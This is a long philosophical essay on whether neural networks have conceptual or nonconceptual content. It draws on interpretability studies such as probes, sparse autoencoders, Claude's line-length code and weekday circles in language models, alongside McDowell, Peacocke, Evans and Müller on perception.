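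Their images belonged to 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five networks, three pretrained on large image collections and two trained from scratch. They used linear probes to predict the class and the separate properties from each network's output vector.

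| Test | What Lovering and Pavlick did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the predictions follow the right visible properties? | Changed one property of an image and kept the rest the same | About 98% correct |
| Is *vertical* the same in every context? | Trained a probe for layout on some classes and tried it on others | About 75% correct when each layout came from only one class in training, and better with more |
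| Can one property be removed without harming the others? | Deleted the direction for layout and probed for all three properties | Mostly yes |
| Do the properties cause the prediction? | Deleted layout and asked for the class | No network passed |

On the last test, a network without information about layout should guess the right one of the three layouts a third of the time. All five networks stayed far above that. When Lovering and Pavlick deleted more directions, performance got worse on every property, including the ones they meant to preserve. The probes could detect *vertical* in the vector, but the classifier seems to have used something else to recognise a class.

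Lovering and Pavlick draw only limited conclusions from this failure, because their deletion method removes only linear information and their main results come from deleting just the most prominent direction. If a network recorded layout along several directions, a probe that relied on the deleted one would fail while the classifier went on using the others. They also tested a different explanation, that the network uses the parts in earlier layers and combines them into a new symbol for the whole class by the last one. As this explanation predicts, the parts became readable before the classes. But until the last layer, the probes' errors mostly didn't match the classifier's. When a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle, for example, the classifier often didn't make the corresponding mistake about the class. Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive.

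The networks were image models from 2022 or earlier, and the classes were simple conjunctions. A dax is horizontal *and* oval *and* clean, in any order, so the tests do not address the contrast between John's loving Mary and Mary's loving John. Lake and Baroni's 2023 study involved much richer combinations but measured behaviour. Othello-GPT comes closer to passing a causal test, since editing the model's representation of one square changed the moves it predicted.

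But the squares of an Othello board also show why passing all four tests would not settle the question. Their states recombine freely, but so do the markers on a map, and on Heck's view maps do not have conceptual content. A board cannot represent that one of two squares is black without showing which one. Free recombination is good evidence for conceptual content only if the elements also enter into something like inference.

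### What interpretability researchers call a concept

Researchers often report finding "concepts" inside networks, usually meaning that some part of the network responds to a category that people have a word for. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) deliberately adopts an undemanding account on which having a concept means having certain abilities, but still requires more than sorting examples correctly. The extension of *cat* is all cats, and its meaning includes connections with other concepts, for example that cats are animals and usually have fur. Räz sees some evidence that networks learn such connections, because they use the same internal features to recognise several classes.

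Methods for finding concepts rely on examples, and a set of examples fits many meanings. One method, TCAV, starts with random pictures and pictures that a researcher has chosen to illustrate a concept. It finds the boundary that best separates the two sets' activation vectors and treats the direction at right angles to that boundary as the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that if the chosen pictures illustrate *basketball* and the basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, the direction might stand for *orange* instead. More pictures help, but some ambiguities remain however many are used. Räz notes, for example, that a region that contains an aeroplane also contains a tube with wings.

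Freiesleben proposes that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or changing it disrupts what the concept does for the model's predictions. He finds the evidence for single units weak on both counts. A well-known method called network dissection compares the region of an image where a unit is active with the region that a person has labelled, and scores the overlap:

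score = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

A unit was said to represent a concept if the area it shared with the concept's label, divided by the total area the two covered, reached a threshold of 0.04. If the unit is active over 100 pixels and the label covers 100 pixels, they need to share only 8, since 8 ÷ 192 is about 0.042. Even the best examples scored only about 0.3. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as representing "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. These figures are evidence against concepts in single units, but not against concepts in distributed patterns, which Freiesleben thinks deserve more study.

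Sparse autoencoders are used to find such patterns. An autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of features. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that we shouldn't conclude from this that network states have parts as sentences do, or that the meaning of "king" in a language model is a sum of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. If you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, you could use some strips in many different words, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

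The features don't look much like basic concepts either. When a small model processed "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, four features accounted for most of the activity. One tracked forms of the word "grow" and another tracked words ending in "-ing". A third seemed to track words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and the fourth seemed to track verbs that go with parts of the body. The "grow" feature carries nearly all of the word's meaning. The other three help describe the word's place in the sentence, which the model needs for prediction.

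Training an autoencoder to use as few features as possible for each input also distorts how it divides content into features. An autoencoder with five features might learn *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can use a single feature by learning *blue square*, *red circle* and the other four combinations, but it then has no feature for blue that can recombine with different shapes. Similarly, an autoencoder that has a feature for the name "Lily" may replace its feature for women's names with one for *women's names except Lily*. Since both autoencoders may describe the same model, we can't tell from their features alone whether the model has a reusable representation of blue. Newer designs reduce the problem by forcing some features to stay general, but Grindrod finds no clear sign that these are building blocks of meaning.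 He prefers a holistic account, on which an expression or a feature gets its meaning from its similarity to all the others.

Räz also uses the phrase "non-conceptual content", for internal states that represent nothing or that represent something people cannot grasp. Freiesleben says the second kind represents a non-human concept, such as a texture typical of sweaters that people never use to recognise sweaters. Both descriptions depend on which concepts people have, whereas the philosophical definition depends on which concepts the subject of the state needs. An edge detector might therefore have conceptual content in Räz's sense, because people know what an edge is, and nonconceptual content in Evans's sense, because the classifier lacks that concept.

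### Shea on concepts and two kinds of computation

Shea's account of concepts makes the connection with inference explicit. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), he calls a computational step content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular contents it starts and ends with. An image classifier's step from certain inputs to the label "train" is reliable because those inputs tend to be pictures of trains. The network has to learn separately which inputs should lead to "cherry". A non-content-specific step works the same way whatever the contents are. "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" imply that Abe flies, and the inference would be just as good with robins in place of sparrows.

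As far as researchers can tell, the steps from layer to layer in an ordinary image classifier are mostly content-specific, with different arrangements of edges leading to different shapes. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every place in the image, but Shea denies that this makes the steps general in his sense, because the weights may have quite different effects on different patterns of edges.

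Shea's distinction differs from whether a representation has parts. A network could represent a blue square with separate elements for *blue* and *square* and still have a response specific to that combination. The distinction also differs from Davies's standard. Suppose someone is disposed to move straight from "*x* is a whale" to "*x* is a mammal", and does so through one mechanism, whichever animal *x* is. That meets Davies's condition for this pattern of inference, but Shea counts the step as content-specific because it works only for whales and mammals.

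According to Shea, human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and are useful because they connect the two. Seeing certain shapes and colours leads automatically to the thought that there is a cat, which is a content-specific step. The same representation of cats can then be used in logical inferences that would work as well for anything else. In later work he describes this as "plug and play" with special-purpose systems. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door can combine the two concepts in a new thought and use it to set up a visual simulation of the move, which may give an answer that logic alone would not.

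Transformers have some non-content-specific mechanisms. An "induction head" finds an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If an invented name such as "Zorvath Klim" has appeared once, the model can complete "Zorvath" with "Klim" even though neither word appeared in its training data. Millière cites such mechanisms as evidence that these networks go beyond content-specific computation, but holds that the difference is a matter of degree. People aren't purely general reasoners either. Like language models, they judge arguments more accurately when the subject matter is familiar and plausible.

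This kind of generality isn't sufficient for concepts. A photocopier copies every letter the same way, and an induction head can copy a word without using its meaning. According to Shea, the best evidence would be a single representation that perception or text activates in a content-specific way and that then takes part in general inference.

In his reply in a *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea responds to Sarah Fisher's observation that language models lack many of the special-purpose systems people use, such as those for movement and navigation. He does not conclude that the models lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined narrowly, as whatever is capable of general-purpose combination, or richly, so that it also requires working memory, control of attention and links with special-purpose systems. Under the narrow definition, some computational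 systems would have concepts but would not be able to think as productively as people do. He also leaves open whether a model that has learned from text which colours are similar already has a special-purpose system for colour. This seems the right way to treat the word, provided that we don't attribute concepts to a network under the narrow definition and then assume it has everything the rich one requires.

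### Detecting Texas, recombining it, and having the concept

Grindrod takes an example from research by Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and their colleagues, and it helps to separate three claims. When a language model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", features for capitals and states become active, then one for Texas, and these raise the probability of "Austin".

The claim that the model *detects* Texas is the easiest to support. It requires a feature that is reliably active when the text is about Texas, and perhaps a case where the feature could misfire. A unit in a classifier can detect edges in this sense, and neither kind of detection requires anything Evans would call a concept.

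To show that the model can recombine its representation of Texas, researchers would have to find the same representation combining with many others. It should contribute to "Austin" when combined with *capital*, and to other answers when combined with *largest city* or *neighbouring state*. Replacing it with features for California should change each answer accordingly. One successful substitution would be evidence for only one combination, and even the weak form of Evans's constraint requires a reasonable range of them. How "fuzzy" binding works suggests that this range may vary between features.

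Whether the model *has the concept* of Texas is a question about the whole model. The evidence includes its ability to draw conclusions about Texas, correct mistakes about it and explain what a state is. We can test these abilities without locating a feature. On Shea's richest definition, a model that can do all of this may still lack the concept.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. A model might have the concept even if an autoencoder finds no single feature for it, and a feature might recombine well in a small network that can do very little else.

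The case for conceptual content therefore differs from one part of a network to another. It is weak for the early layers of an image classifier, whose features feed into fixed, content-specific steps. It is stronger for those deep features of a language model that many later computations can use in different combinations, but the evidence comes from selected examples and doesn't yet show how widely these features can be combined.

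### Could all network content be conceptual?

No philosopher seems to defend the view that all the content in neural networks is conceptual. The loosest standard for having a concept would support that view, but it would also credit infants and frogs with concepts and erase the distinction between conceptual and nonconceptual content.

A better argument combines two of McDowell's claims. The first is that what goes on in a subject's parts has merely "as if" content, and the second is that all of the subject's own content is conceptual. An image classifier is not a subject, so on this view nothing in it literally has content. If a language model is a subject, its beliefs have conceptual content and its internal features have only "as if" content. Any literal content a network has would then be conceptual.

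This argument requires both of McDowell's premises and the assumption that a language model is a subject, though it doesn't depend on a loose standard for concepts. Someone who thinks Othello-GPT can misrepresent a square has already rejected the first premise, and Heck's example of revising a mental map counts against the second.

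## Fine grain, analogue format and continuous codes

If a state's parts fail to recombine, we have a reason to deny that its content is conceptual, but we learn little about what that content is like. Philosophers have also proposed positive marks of nonconceptual content. They hold that perception is finer-grained than thought, has an analogue format, and presents distances without measuring them in any unit. Networks look like good candidates on all three counts because their activations vary continuously.

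### The dispute over "that shade"

In *Mind and World*, McDowell holds that the woman looking at Evans's two paint chips has concepts for their colours besides *red*. She can look at a chip and think "that shade", and this demonstrative concept picks out exactly the shade she sees. When she then judges that the chip is red, she only moves from a more determinate concept to a less determinate one.

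A concept has to be usable in thought, so McDowell adds that the capacity behind "that shade" must outlast the sample, if only briefly. Otherwise it would resemble Wittgenstein's example of a person who claims to know how tall he is and puts a hand on top of his head to prove it. Kelly calls this the re-identification condition. It causes trouble for McDowell because, as Diana Raffman points out, people are far better at telling shades apart than at remembering them. Someone may see that two colour chips differ but, when shown one of them again a moment later, be unable to say which it is. She saw the shade without having a concept of it that meets McDowell's condition.

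Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, argues that a better memory for shades would not make colour experience conceptual. Someone's first experience of a shade is already specific, even though nobody can recognise a shade on first seeing it. And even if humans could remember shades as finely as they see them, a person without that ability could still match a colour chip against samples in front of her.

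In response, some conceptualists weaken the condition, as Bill Brewer does, or drop it, as Philippe Chuard does. The drawback is that a concept that lapses when the sample is gone can be used only in thoughts the perceiver has while looking at the sample, a much smaller role than concepts usually have.

In the priority objection, Heck grants that a perceiver has the demonstrative concept *that shade* and asks why she has it. The natural answer is that she sees the shade. But then her experience had its fine-grained content before the concept was available, so that content cannot come from the concept. Peacocke adds that *that shade* contains the general concept *shade*, which a small child could lack while seeing colours perfectly well. Brewer replies that seeing a colour sample simply is being in a state whose content includes *that shade*, so the experience is not a prior cause of her having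 the concept. He still has to explain why looking at a sample should require an ability to think about it.

Kelly also objects that "that colour" misses some differences in how things look. A white wall that is partly in sunlight looks the same colour all over, yet the bright part and the shaded part look different, and "that colour" refers to the same white in both places. Although Peacocke is a nonconceptualist, he thinks that concepts of lighting could capture the difference.

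The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if McDowell is right that a perceiver has a concept for every shade she sees, this only answers an argument against conceptualism. To establish conceptualism, he would have to show that she could not see a shade without having a concept for it.

Raffman's observation concerns human memory and may not hold for networks. When a language model takes an image as input, the vectors it computes for each patch remain available, unchanged, while the image stays in its context. In principle, the model could compare a new patch with an earlier one as finely as it compares two patches of a single image. It might therefore satisfy the re-identification condition where people fail it. The priority objection would still apply, because a stored vector must already carry information about the shade before any later process can pick the shade out.

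### Peacocke's scenarios

We can know that a nonconceptual content is fine-grained without knowing how to state it. Peacocke's 1992 essay *Scenarios, concepts and perception* offers a two-step method for stating the content of spatial perception.

The first step is to choose an origin and axes and label them by the perceiver's body. The origin might be the centre of her chest, with axes running from back to front, left to right and down to up. The labels matter when, for example, a woman facing a fountain turns her body to the right but keeps her eyes on it. The image on her retina may stay the same, but she now sees the fountain as off to her left instead of straight ahead.

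The second step is to say, for each point around the origin, identified by its direction and distance, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour, texture and orientation. Doing this for every point gives one way of filling out the space around her. Perception is never perfectly exact, so the content of her experience is the set of all such ways that would make the experience correct. If the fountain looks about four metres away, the set may include ways that put it at 3.9 or 4.1 metres, but none that puts it at seven. Peacocke calls this kind of content a scenario. To find out whether the experience is accurate, we place the origin and axes on her body and check whether the real layout of surfaces belongs to the set.

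The woman needs none of the concepts in this description, including the concept of a metre. A theorist using feet would put the fountain about 13 feet away and pick out the same set of ways. She just sees it as *that* far away. She may judge correctly that her hose will reach it without knowing the distance in any unit. Peacocke argues that contents built like sentences cannot accommodate this unit-free precision.

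Spatial content includes more than scenarios. A square tile standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, even though both experiences represent the same surfaces in the same places. Peacocke therefore recognises a second kind of content, which can, for example, represent the figure as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides or about the bisectors of its angles.

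The choice of a single origin is also questionable. Gallagher (2026), in *Nothing to it*, argues that the "zero-point" that phenomenologists locate in the body is a misleading abstraction, because perception and action involve several perspectives, with axes relative to different parts of the body. Peacocke's method could probably accommodate this by using more than one origin. The method is harder to apply to an image classifier, which has no body and whose edge detectors locate edges relative to the frame of a photograph.

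### How Claude tracks the length of a line

A language model has no body either, but at least one tracks something like a distance from its current position. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width, so a model that learns to predict text has to predict where the line breaks fall. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues 2026, first published in October 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives its text as a series of numbered chunks, without an image of the page. It has to estimate the length of the current line and the width of the document's lines, and then whether the next word will fit.

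Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the line breaks with high probability. They found ten early-layer features that track the length of the line so far. Each is active over a range of lengths that overlaps its neighbours' ranges, and the ranges widen as the line gets longer. When they averaged the activation vectors for each length from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

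They then tested whether the model uses this curve. In one prompt, the last line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit, so the model predicted a line break. They replaced the part of the activation that codes for 42 with the average for other lengths, and this alone changed whether the model predicted a break. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

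To compare the length of the line with the available width, some of the model's attention heads in effect rotate one curve against the other, so that each length lines up with a slightly greater width. The match is therefore closest when the line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output indicates roughly how many characters remain.

The number of characters remaining is a distance from the current position to the edge of the line, so this code resembles a scenario with one axis and an origin. The resemblance is limited because Peacocke's origin belongs to a perceiver to whom the surroundings appear some way, and these results could hold even if the edge of the line did not appear to Claude in any way. But the code, like a scenario, does seem to represent distance without units.

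### About 42 characters, without a unit

Two invented features are enough to show how this works. Suppose that feature A is most active at 35 characters and feature B at 50. Each has an activity of 1 at its peak, which falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 15 characters. For a line of 42 characters,

A = 1 − (42 − 35) ÷ 15 = 0.53

B = 1 − (50 − 42) ÷ 15 = 0.47.

Neither activity settles the length alone, because A would also be 0.53 at 28 characters and B would also be 0.47 at 58. Together they do settle it. A researcher can recover the length by multiplying each peak by its feature's activity and adding the results:

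0.53 × 35 + 0.47 × 50 ≈ 42.

At 43 characters the two activities would be 0.47 and 0.53, so one extra character changes each by only 0.07. If noise lowered A by 0.33 and raised B by the same amount, the calculation would give 47 characters, an error of five. Errors of that size are typical of the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the length from Claude's activations. So it is reasonable to say that the state represents the line as *about* 42 characters long, much as a scenario includes a range of distances. The same amount of noise produces a larger error where the features have wider ranges.

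The researcher supplies the figures 35 and 50 to calculate the length. Someone who measured lines in groups of five characters would put the peaks at 7 and 10 and get 8.4 from the same two activities, which is the same length. The numeral "42", by contrast, gives the length as a multiple of a unit, so changing the unit requires a different numeral. The network also does not have to turn its code into a numeral, because its attention heads can compare length and width directly.

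The lack of a unit is less striking here than in the fountain case, because characters come in whole numbers and the obvious way to measure a line's length is to count them. The closest human parallel may be the impression that there are about forty dots on a screen. People can have that impression without counting, and psychologists usually describe it as analogue.

### Two meanings of "analogue"

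In 1981, Fred Dretske defined digital and analogue form by how much information a signal carries. A signal carries the information that *s* is F in digital form if it carries no information about *s* beyond what follows from *s* being F. It carries the information in analogue form if it carries more than that. A warning light that comes on when a fuel tank holds less than five litres carries that fact in digital form. A fuel gauge needle pointing to three litres carries the same fact in analogue form, because it also indicates how much fuel is left.

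Nonconceptualists who use this definition hold that perception is analogue and belief is digital. A person can believe that there is a cup on the table and have no opinion about its colour, but a person who sees the cup will normally also see its colour, size and position on the table.

By this standard, most hidden layers are analogue. If a layer carries the information that a photograph shows a cup, it usually also carries information about the cup's size and position, which the printed label "cup" does not. But the standard is too easy to meet to distinguish nonconceptual content from conceptual content. The brain state that realises the man's belief may also vary slightly with how the cup looked when he saw it, but that would not make the cup's colour part of what he believes.

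The other meaning of "analogue" concerns the vehicle. In a mercury thermometer, the column rises with the temperature, so differences in height correspond to differences in temperature. Most researchers think that people and many animals represent approximate numbers in a similar way, with some quantity in the brain varying with the number.

### Beck's argument from approximate numbers

Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that certain mental states cannot recombine as the generality constraint requires, and therefore have nonconceptual content. He bases his argument on analogue magnitude states, which pigeons and other animals use to tell amounts apart. These states obey Weber's law, so how reliably an animal can tell two amounts apart depends on their ratio rather than their difference.

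Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, sets out the argument with a study of six-month-old infants by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke. Infants who had got used to seeing 8 dots looked longer at 16 but not at 12, and those used to 16 looked longer at 32 but not at 24. They seemed to need a ratio of about one to two to tell two numbers apart. Such an infant can apparently represent 8 as fewer than 16, and 12 as fewer than 24, but not 12 as fewer than 16. If her representations of 12 and 16 were concepts, she should be able to combine them in that way too.

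Clarke objects that discrimination becomes gradually less reliable, whereas this argument treats it as stopping at a certain ratio. Sanford and Halberda found that, given enough trials, adults could tell 50 from 51 at better than chance. For 398 of the 410 participants, a model on which accuracy declines smoothly predicted the responses better than one on which people eventually give up and guess. The infants had too few trials for a weak ability to show. If Clarke is right, a creature that can represent 12 and 16 can also represent one as fewer than the other, though it will often make mistakes. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* suggests another reply, that animals could have "numerical-ish" concepts, which represent amounts diffusely and still meet the constraint.

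Clarke's reply defeats the argument from thresholds, but it doesn't establish that representations of approximate number are concepts. They enter into comparisons and, in five-year-olds, into rough addition and subtraction. This is still a narrow range, whereas someone with the concept *twelve* can also think that twelve is even or that it is her lucky number. More generally, an analogue format doesn't prevent a representation from having parts that recombine. Clarke thinks this holds for early vision and visual imagery as well. This bears on Ned Block's 2023 view, which Beck has discussed, that perception is by nature nonconceptual and iconic, or picture-like. An analogue format would not be enough to show that perception is nonconceptual.

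### Number codes in networks

In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported that units tuned to number had emerged in a vision network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition* says these units have coding properties characteristic of number neurons in the brain, each of which responds best to a preferred number of items. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, the tuning can come from adding up the activity of simpler units, some of which become more active as the number rises and others less active. A unit that needs input from both kinds will be most active at an intermediate number.

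Such tuning does not require training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, which destroyed what it had learned. They still found units tuned to number when they tested it with patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three sets of images. This is a difficulty for the claim that the units represent number, because on theories that derive a state's function from training, the units of a shuffled network have no function and so respond to number without representing it. Training may matter more for photographs of real scenes. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks and humans* found a contrast between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet and concluded that coding number in such scenes depends on experience.

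Tuned units also fit the thermometer model poorly, because each one's activity rises and then falls as the number increases. Stoianov and Zorzi's network, which they trained to reconstruct 51,200 images of up to 32 objects, fits better. As *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* explains, the activity of some of its units changed steadily in one direction with the number of objects, and no unit had to be tuned to a particular number.

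Language models usually receive numbers as digits or words. Different studies have reported that these models space numbers logarithmically, encode them linearly, or use a separate circle for each digit. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the first two accounts by putting 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences and measuring the distances between the resulting activation vectors. On a linear scale, 100 and 200 are ten times as far apart as 10 and 20. On a logarithmic scale the two distances are equal, because both pairs have a ratio of two. At the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was clearest, the measured distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and at 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. Linear spacing was never the best fit for numbers, durations or distances in either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B.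 Linear probes may still succeed because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. This is the kind of gradual change Clarke describes in people. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference, although its internal spacing was also logarithmic. Even in Llama, the spacing may not drive the answers. At an early layer, pushing Llama's activations along the direction for magnitude had about four times the effect of a random push, but at a late layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Cacioli tested only one straight direction, so the late layers might use magnitude in some other way.

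The results for durations and distances are evidence against content without units. Expressions for different amounts in the same unit had more similar vectors than expressions for equal amounts in different units. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" thus have different vectors. Peacocke, following Frege, counts two concepts as different if someone could rationally judge that one applies without judging that the other does. A person who has not done the conversion could believe that a song lasts 120 seconds without believing that it lasts two minutes. Because the code also distinguishes the two expressions, it resembles thought more than it resembles the sight of a distance, despite its smooth logarithmic spacing. However, the vectors might differ only because the words in the prompt do.

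### Days of the week: a ring or seven points

Joshua Engels and colleagues studied a circular code in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They gave language models 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. In many layers, the vectors for the days lay around a circle, and so did those for the months. A circle suits this arithmetic because adding two days is the same turn from any starting day. If each day takes up a seventh of the circle, or about 51 degrees, the turn is about 103 degrees, and it takes Sunday to Tuesday. But a model may have the circles without being able to do the task. GPT-2 has both circles and gets hardly any of the answers right.

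The points between a model's vectors for Monday and Tuesday may not stand for the times between them, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do, since phrases for early and late times moved a day's vector slightly towards the day before or the day after. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

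They found that adding a clock time moved a day's vector round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, moved it about as far. Then, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they pushed the day's vector halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does encode the time of day, but not on the circle.

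The gaps between days do not represent uncertainty either. When a sentence said that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector moved from its day towards the centre of the circle rather than round it towards the other day. When Gupta and colleagues moved vectors round the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, later activity hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model were rounding to the nearest day. An earlier study had found smooth changes in behaviour, but it intervened close to the output, where a change in the vector almost directly affects the probabilities of the answers. These findings concern days, which are discrete. Results for colours may well differ, and Gupta and colleagues leave them for future work.

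### Continuous content or only a continuous code

Reading graded content into the weekday circle would clearly be a mistake. A researcher can draw a smooth curve through the seven points, but the stretches between them appear to represent nothing, and the points themselves represent what people mean by "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. Showing that the content is graded as well as the code requires evidence that intermediate states occur on ordinary inputs and that later processing treats them as intermediate values. The evidence on both points is much stronger for Claude's code for line length. Every length from 1 to 150 occurs in suitable text, and replacing the code for one length with the code for another changes whether the model breaks the line.

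Graded content could still be conceptual. Someone who thinks that the room is at 21.4 degrees is thinking of one value in a continuous range, and she needs the concept of a degree to do so. A continuous format could also carry content that isn't graded. For example, a needle that can stop anywhere on a dial could be used only to show whether a vote has passed. We therefore can't tell what kind of content a code has by asking whether the code is continuous.

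Heck's approach is more promising because it looks at how a state interacts with others. In Claude, the codes for length and width interact through their geometry, when an attention head rotates one curve relative to the other. This is closer to laying one ruler alongside another than to drawing a conclusion from two premises. The case for nonconceptual content is therefore stronger here than for the days of the week. It would be weaker if the model also turned out to use the same code to answer questions about how long a line is, or to supply premises when it reasons about page layout.

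The length code doesn't fit the usual picture of nonconceptual format either. Jerry Fodor thought that each part of an iconic representation, such as a photograph, depicts part of the scene, however the representation is cut up. If we remove feature B from the code for a line of 42 characters, the remainder weakly signals a line of about 35 characters rather than representing part of the original line. Overlapping tuning curves seem to be a good candidate for a mental representation that is like neither a picture nor a sentence, though Fodor could think of none.

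### Telling apart more than one can name

Like the woman with the paint chips, a network may discriminate more than it can name. For example, a classifier with units tuned to number may have labels for many objects but none for numbers. Discriminating more than it can name isn't enough to give a network nonconceptual content, or content of any kind. A pair of scales also responds to very small differences in weight that it can't name, and it has no content.

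In language models, words can instead be more fine-grained than internal representations. For example, Claude can write any number from 1 to 150, but probes can read the length of a line from its activations only to within about five characters. The same may be true of colour in models that take images. The six-digit colour codes used on web pages name 16,777,216 colours, more than people can tell apart, and a language model can write all of them. If being able to write a name were enough for having a concept, the model's concepts would be fine enough for any shade, and McDowell could defend conceptualism about the model without the demonstrative concept "that shade".

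Being able to write a shade's name is not enough to have a concept of it, since a model that can print the code for a certain dark red may be unable to pick out that red from a row of similar patches. To test for the concept, we could show the model a patch, ask for the code, and later ask whether a second patch is the same shade. If the model failed, but some internal state still distinguished the two patches and affected what the model did, the case would be much closer to Evans's original one.

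For line length, comparing models could be more informative. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny language models can break lines correctly given enough context. If one of these models used the same kind of curve but could not reason about numbers at all, then being in such a state would not require number concepts, whether or not Claude has them. The state would then be nonconceptual on the state view. On the content view, we would still have to compare what the code represents with the content of a person's thought that the line is 42 characters long. They differ in precision, because if the line has 43 characters, the thought is false and the code is only slightly inaccurate. But a person could also think that the line is *about* 42 characters long, and that thought requires concepts too.

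## From features to concepts: encapsulation and learning

Grain and format are properties of a state at a single moment, but some philosophers look at how a system comes to be in that state. They ask whether the system's other knowledge helped produce it, or whether the state could occur before the system learned the relevant concepts.

### Content from the bottom up

Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, hold that perceptual content is nonconceptual if and only if the perceptual system retrieves it "bottom-up", without influence from what the perceiver knows or believes. It makes no difference which concepts the perceiver has. They imagine a future civilisation with a word for zero-crossings. Its members' visual systems would still compute zero-crossings without drawing on anything else they know, so the content would still be nonconceptual.

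Recordings of brain activity give the idea some support. Signals from a picture reach the first visual area of the cortex after about 40 milliseconds. At about 100 milliseconds, the brain responds the same way to words and to meaningless strings of consonants. The responses begin to differ at about 150 milliseconds, and the meaning of a word registers only at about 250. The visual system therefore seems to extract shapes before meaning can affect them, though Raftopoulos and Müller admit that the evidence is far from conclusive.

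Their criterion allows feedback between early visual areas, provided that no signals come in from outside early vision. It also allows general assumptions built into vision, such as the assumption that surfaces are mostly continuous, because a perceiver cannot override these or use them for anything else. But it excludes knowledge about particular kinds of object. If someone recognises a cup by matching it to a stored template, the resulting content is conceptual, because the template comes from earlier encounters with cups. On this account, nonconceptual content extends roughly as far as what Marr called the 2½-D sketch, which represents the visible surfaces from the viewer's position.

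### Müller's grounding argument

Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, argues that without such content nobody could learn to see. A computer that receives a string of ones and zeros from a camera can relate these symbols to other symbols, but it is unclear how they could come to stand for anything outside the computer. Müller compares the computer to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows English instructions for rearranging Chinese characters and never learns what they mean. Attaching a camera to the room would not help him learn, because it would only give him more characters.

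A newborn infant has the same problem with the signals from her eyes, yet infants learn to see. Müller concludes that they must be born with processing that lays the scene out in space and separates objects. Its rules might be as simple as joining neighbouring elements and closing gaps between pieces of an edge. Since this processing comes before any acquired concepts, its content cannot depend on them. Müller leaves it to experiments to determine whether knowledge can influence the processing later in life.

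This argument allows for innate concepts, which a nativist would happily accept. Neural networks also give reason to doubt that much has to be innate. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, starts with random weights and so has no edge detectors before training. Its designers build in little more than the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. A transformer that receives an image as a series of patches has even less built-in spatial structure, yet it can also learn to recognise objects. Müller could reply that sorting pictures correctly doesn't make them pictures *of* anything for the network. That may be true, but an innate rule for joining edges wouldn't make them pictures of anything either.

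### The vase and the faces

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Tye's counterexample to the encapsulation criterion, a drawing that can look like either a vase or two faces. Having the concept *vase* may help someone see the vase, but a person without that concept could see the drawing divided up in exactly the same way. The content is therefore nonconceptual by the usual definition, even if knowledge helped to produce it.

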